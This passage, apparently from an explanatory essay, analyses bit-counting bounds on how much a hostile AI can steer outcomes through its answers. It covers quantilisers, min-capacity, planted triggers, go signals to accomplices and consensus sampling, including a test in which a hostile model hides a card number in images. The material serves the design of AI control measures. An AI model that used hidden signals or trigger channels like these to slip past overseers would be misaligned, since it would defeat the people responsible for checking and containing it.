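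In the last row, any answer the AI gives is in effect a random acceptable one. Fischer compares this to a quantiliser, a proposed AI design that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely to do harm as one that picks from all its options, because harmful options can be at most 100 times as common in that 1% as they are overall. Operators who insist on acceptable answers make a similar selection before the AI chooses anything, which can raise the baseline in the same way.

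Fischer admits that it isn't clear how to choose m in practice, although easier problems with known solutions might give an idea of S. His argument that D is small assumes that an answer is dangerous only if somebody designed it to be, and he makes this assumption only for fairly modest goals. One commenter doubted that the assumption holds for anything powerful enough to change who controls the world, because such technology could usually take over the world as well, but thought the method very useful for less ambitious work. Fischer calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody ever build such an AI.

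Go signals are also a problem for the first claim. If an accomplice has agreed to treat half of all acceptable answers as an order to begin, D is half of S, so no value of m is both well above D and well below S.

### One bit, or one important bit?

The database story came from Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, who counted the choice of database as one bit. Another commenter replied that Fischer's method would not give the AI that bit. If two answers qualify, the AI can pick one of two complete plans, but it can't look for the most important detail in a plan and set it as it likes.

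Suppose a finished plan has 1,000 two-way details, and the operators let the AI reverse any one of them or leave the plan alone. The AI is choosing among 1,001 plans, so it chooses about ten bits, even though it changes at most one detail. If just one of the reversals opens a security hole, a random choice among the plans would open it one time in 1,001, but the AI can open it every time. If the operators instead draw two of the 1,001 plans at random and let the AI choose between them, it chooses only one bit and can open the hole only about 0.2% of the time.

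The reply is therefore right about Fischer's method, and for rare dangers the difference is enormous. But Gwern was describing a common danger. Suppose half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database. If only one plan qualifies, there is a 50% chance that it is insecure, even without a hostile choice. If two qualify, there is a 75% chance that the AI has at least one insecure plan to choose. If the AI can set the database directly, it can raise the chance to 100%. That is only twice 50%, as the bit-counting bound requires, but a 50% chance is already far too high.

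Gwern's count of one bit is defensible too. In one version of the story, the AI suppresses every plan that uses the safer database and lets the rest through. This discards half of the plans, which is one bit by the measure Yudkowsky proposed. Discarding half of the plans can at most double the share of harmful ones among the rest, so this count gives the same limit.

Another commenter in the thread warned that one bit of hostile choice might substantially increase the chance of doom, depending on how chaos and quantum randomness work. By choosing the bit, the AI can at most double the chance of doom that a random bit would carry, so the increase can be substantial only if that chance is already substantial.

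### A limit on any kind of gain

So far we have mostly treated harm as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, have a more general version of the bound. They study how much a spy gains from a leak, which depends on what the spy wants. One spy may need a whole password, while another would settle for part of it, or for guessing it within three tries.

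Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a way to cover all these cases. A gain function specifies how much the receiver gains by taking each action in each possible state of the world. Without a message, the receiver's best choice is the action with the highest expected gain, given what the receiver already knows. With a message, the receiver can choose a different action for each possible message. The Miracle Theorem implies that a k-bit message can multiply the expected gain by at most 2^k, whatever the receiver knew beforehand and whatever the receiver values, as long as no gain is negative.

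The proof for a k-bit message imagines someone who guesses it:

1. Let G be the average gain of a receiver who gets the message. Somebody else doesn't get it, so this person picks one of the 2^k possible messages at random and does what the receiver would do on getting that one.
2. The guess is right one time in 2^k, whatever the truth is. On those occasions the guesser gains exactly what the receiver would, which contributes G/2^k to the guesser's average.
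3. Wrong guesses can't reduce that average, because no gain is negative.
4. The guesser therefore averages at least G/2^k, and the best uninformed action does at least as well. So G is at most 2^k times what the best uninformed actor could expect.

When messages are partly random, the number of possible messages overstates what they can do. Min-capacity corrects for this. Each possible message has a highest probability, reached in the state of the world that makes it most likely. The min-capacity, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, explains that if the state of the world completely determines the message, each of these probabilities is 1 and the sum is the number of possible messages.

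In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a medical test that detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 93% of healthy people. The highest probability of a positive result is 0.90, for someone with cancer, and the highest probability of a negative result is 0.93, for someone without it. These sum to 1.83, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.83, or about 0.87 bits.

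If one person in 125 has the cancer, the test doesn't help somebody who only wants to guess correctly as often as possible. Most positives are false alarms, so "no cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive test. But if correctly identifying a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy person, the test multiplies the expected gain by exactly 1.83. No other values or rate of cancer could make this factor larger. For this reason, *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) calls min-capacity the most robust estimate of leakage.

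The limit even covers facts that the message isn't about. Bordenabe and colleagues give an example with three possible passwords, A, B and C. A user has to change to a different password but still uses the old one on another account. An onlooker then sees one letter that is not the new password. This raises the onlooker's chance of guessing the new password from one third to one half. It does the same for the old password, because that letter is now the most likely candidate. Both chances rise by a factor of 1.5, the most that the min-capacity of the observation allows.

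An overseer can therefore apply the bound without foreseeing which fact an AI's message will give away. The credit-score leak that Schroeder de Witt described stays within the same limit. If half of all customers default, the program's owner can guess correctly half the time without the leaked bit and every time with it.

### Why average information is the wrong limit

Information theorists usually measure a channel by the average amount of information it carries. Mestel recounts Geoffrey Smith's objection to this measure. Suppose a system reveals a whole secret one eighth of the time and nothing otherwise. On average it leaks only an eighth of the secret's bits, which looks fairly secure, but if the secret is a cryptographic key, an attacker gets the key one time in eight.

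This problem would be worse for a designer who limited an AI to one bit on average. The AI could send a 50-bit password one time in a hundred and a blank message otherwise. That would reveal half a bit of the password on average, but it would raise the receiver's chance of opening the lock from 2^-50 to about 1%. The min-capacity is more than 43 bits, which correctly allows for an increase of that size. A bit limit has to apply to every message the AI could send, however rarely it sends it.

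Mestel also extended the theory to conversations. If the system isn't random, one counts the different records the receiver could end up with for each way of conducting the conversation, and takes the largest count. For systems with a finite number of internal states, Mestel proved that the flow of information grows either in proportion to time or only in proportion to its logarithm, and a fast algorithm can determine which.

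If an AI can ring an alarm only once, the number of bits it chooses grows slowly. If the receiver notices the exact second, the AI can choose among about 31.5 million moments in a year, or 25 bits. After ten years the total is only 28 bits. An AI that answers a yes/no question every second chooses 31.5 million bits in the first year. Even 25 bits can multiply a risk by more than 30 million, so slow growth keeps the risk low only if the baseline risk is very low.

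### Which baseline to multiply

The security theorem uses the best an uninformed actor could do as its baseline, while the bit-counting bound uses a message drawn at random. These baselines can differ, and both differ from what would happen if the AI sent nothing.

Suppose a burglar can get into a building only when the guards are away, which is half of all nights. The burglar gains 1 from a successful break-in and loses 4 if caught. Trying without knowing whether the guards are there would lose 1.5 on average, so the burglar stays home. Then an AI that can see the guards starts sending one bit each night, "go" or "wait". The burglar obeys it and now breaks in successfully on half of all nights.

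| Starting point | Successful break-ins | Doubled for one bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message, so the burglar stays at home | 0% | 0% |
| A coin flip decides between "go" and "wait" | 25% | 50% |
| A burglar who goes in every night regardless | 50% | 100% |

The top row gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the burglar's willingness to obey. The baseline has to include that willingness, as it did for the two countries watching a coin. An overseer would make the same mistake if they measured risk by how often disasters happened before the AI was switched on.

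The random draw gives exactly the right limit here, but the overseer has to know how the burglar will respond to each message. The best uninformed actor gives a looser but still correct limit, and finding it requires knowing only what burglars could do if they tried. This limit is never lower than the one from a random draw, because a random message leads the receiver to one of several actions, and on average these can't do better than the best single action. An overseer who doesn't know what receivers have agreed among themselves should therefore start from what they are capable of.

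The burglar example also shows why the theorem excludes negative gains. The burglar's own profit rises from 0 to 0.5 a night, and no finite factor turns 0 into 0.5. The theorem still applies to the victim's losses if we count each successful break-in as 1 and anything else as 0. The prospect of punishment may keep people from acting in ignorance, but it doesn't limit how much a message can add once they trust the sender.

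### The mechanisms compared

With the baseline chosen in this way, the bound applies to each of the mechanisms in turn. "No limit" means that the formula gives a chance of 1 or more:

| Mechanism | Bits the sender chooses | Baseline probability | Highest possible chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 50-bit password, one try | 1 | 2^-50 | 2^-49, about 1 in 560 trillion |
| Random 50-bit password, one try | 50 | 2^-50 | no limit |
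| One spot on Earth, receiver can search 1,000 square metres | 1 | about 2^-39 | about 2^-38, or 1 in 275 billion |
| One spot on Earth, receiver can search 1,000 square metres | 39 | about 2^-39 | no limit |
| Random 40-bit trigger, one try | 1 | 2^-40 | 2^-39, about 1 in 550 billion |
| Trigger that depends on which of two years a prompt gives | 1 | 1/2 | no limit |
| Vote in a committee of nine, the others voting at random | 1 | 1/2 | no limit |
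| Go signal to troops already in position | 1 | 1/2 | no limit |
| Choice between a secure database and an insecure one | 1 | 1/2 | no limit |

One bit hardly helps against a good lock, but it decides the outcome in most of the last four rows. The exception is the committee vote, where one bit raises the chance of the outcome the sender wants only from 50% to 64%, because the other members' votes usually determine the result.

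The low baselines in the table hold only if nobody has tied the available messages to the secret. Suppose an accomplice already has the 50-bit password and is waiting for a yes from the AI before using it. The lock hasn't changed, but a yes is now enough to get it opened, so the baseline rises from 2^-50 to one half. Planting a trigger raises the baseline in the same way, as in the 41-bit example.

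Leverage therefore doesn't refute the bound. A prepared mechanism raises the baseline chance of harm, so the bound allows a correspondingly higher chance. The same applies to the size of the harm. If one signal starts a thousand attacks and its absence starts none, a random bit causes 500 attacks on average and a hostile sender can cause 1,000. The sender has only doubled the expected damage from a baseline set by the people who prepared the attacks.

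Two risks can grow by the same factor but differ greatly in importance. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system has 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a leak reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. The chance of guessing all the passwords at once rises from 2^-10,000 to 2^-9,990, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one password, for a user of the guesser's choice, rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 2^10. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both the factor and the difference between the two probabilities are large.

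One bit can raise the chance of harm by at most 50 percentage points, and only when a random message would cause the harm exactly half the time. This is because one bit can at most double the baseline, the chance that a random message causes the harm. Doubling a baseline below one half adds less than 50 points, and a baseline above one half leaves less than 50 points to add. For ten bits, the largest possible increase is 99.9 points, from a baseline of 1 in 1,024. A few bits can therefore add most to the danger when a random message would already cause harm fairly often.

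### Consensus sampling

A recent proposal gives a similar guarantee with a different baseline. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models when some of them may be hostile and nobody knows which. The operators assume that at least s of the models are safe, and choose a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round goes like this:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an answer from it.
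2. Calculate how likely each model was to give that answer.
3. Average the s lowest of these probabilities, and divide the result by the average of all of them.
4. Release the answer with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise start a new round, and after R failed rounds release nothing.

Suppose one of three models is hostile and gives a particular answer half the time, while each of the two safe models gives it one time in a thousand. The two lowest probabilities average 0.001 and all three average about 0.167, so when that answer is drawn, the procedure releases it only 0.6% of the time. Each round therefore has a 0.1% chance of drawing and releasing the answer, the same as the chance that a safe model would give it. If all three models were equally likely to give an answer, the procedure would always release it.

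Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. They also showed that the procedure produces the same results as a simpler one, in which the safe models alone draw R answers and the hostile models can influence only which of these, if any, is returned. The hostile models have R + 1 options, including returning no answer, so they choose at most log2(R + 1) bits. Returning no answer counts as safe, so only the other R options could do harm, which is why the bound has a factor of R.

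Fischer's method also leaves a hostile AI with a few answers that it didn't select. But his baseline treats all acceptable answers as equally likely, whereas the baseline here uses the answers that safe models would give, which is closer to the risk people already accept when they use an ordinary model. The method here also makes planted triggers harder to exploit, since an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more models than the operators allowed for. The operators still need some reason to believe that s of the models are safe, which the theorem doesn't provide.

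The procedure often lets through dangers that are common in the safe models' outputs. If those models recommend the insecure database half the time, it will often release that recommendation too. Kalai and colleagues tested a similar case in which a hostile source hid secrets of 1 to 16 bits in random 64-bit strings. An ordinary random string already matches a one-bit secret half the time, so the procedure had little basis for rejecting strings that contained one. It suppressed longer secrets much more strongly.

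They also tried the procedure on images. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, while the third, hostile source hid a 20-digit card number in pictures that looked equally ordinary. Picking a source at random would release a number one time in three. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released one, whether R was 1, 2, 3 or 4. It gave no picture for 37% of the prompts with R at 1, but always gave one with R at 4. The test was easy because the hostile source assigned a probability of 1 to its own picture, which made it stand out. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of releasing a number could be as high as about 12%.

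A larger practical difficulty is that safe models may rarely agree on how likely an answer is. Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by overlap, which is 1 if the safe models give every answer with the same probability and 0 if they never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Fifty rounds lower that limit to about 0.5%, but the guarantee then allows up to 50 times the safe models' risk. If the overlap is one in a million, reaching the same limit takes about ten million rounds, and the guarantee allows up to about ten million times the risk.

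Overlap is likely to be high for yes/no decisions and other tightly specified answers, but it can be tiny for long passages of free text. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. Ten answers that can be combined, with 50 rounds each, could raise the risk by a factor of about 10^17.
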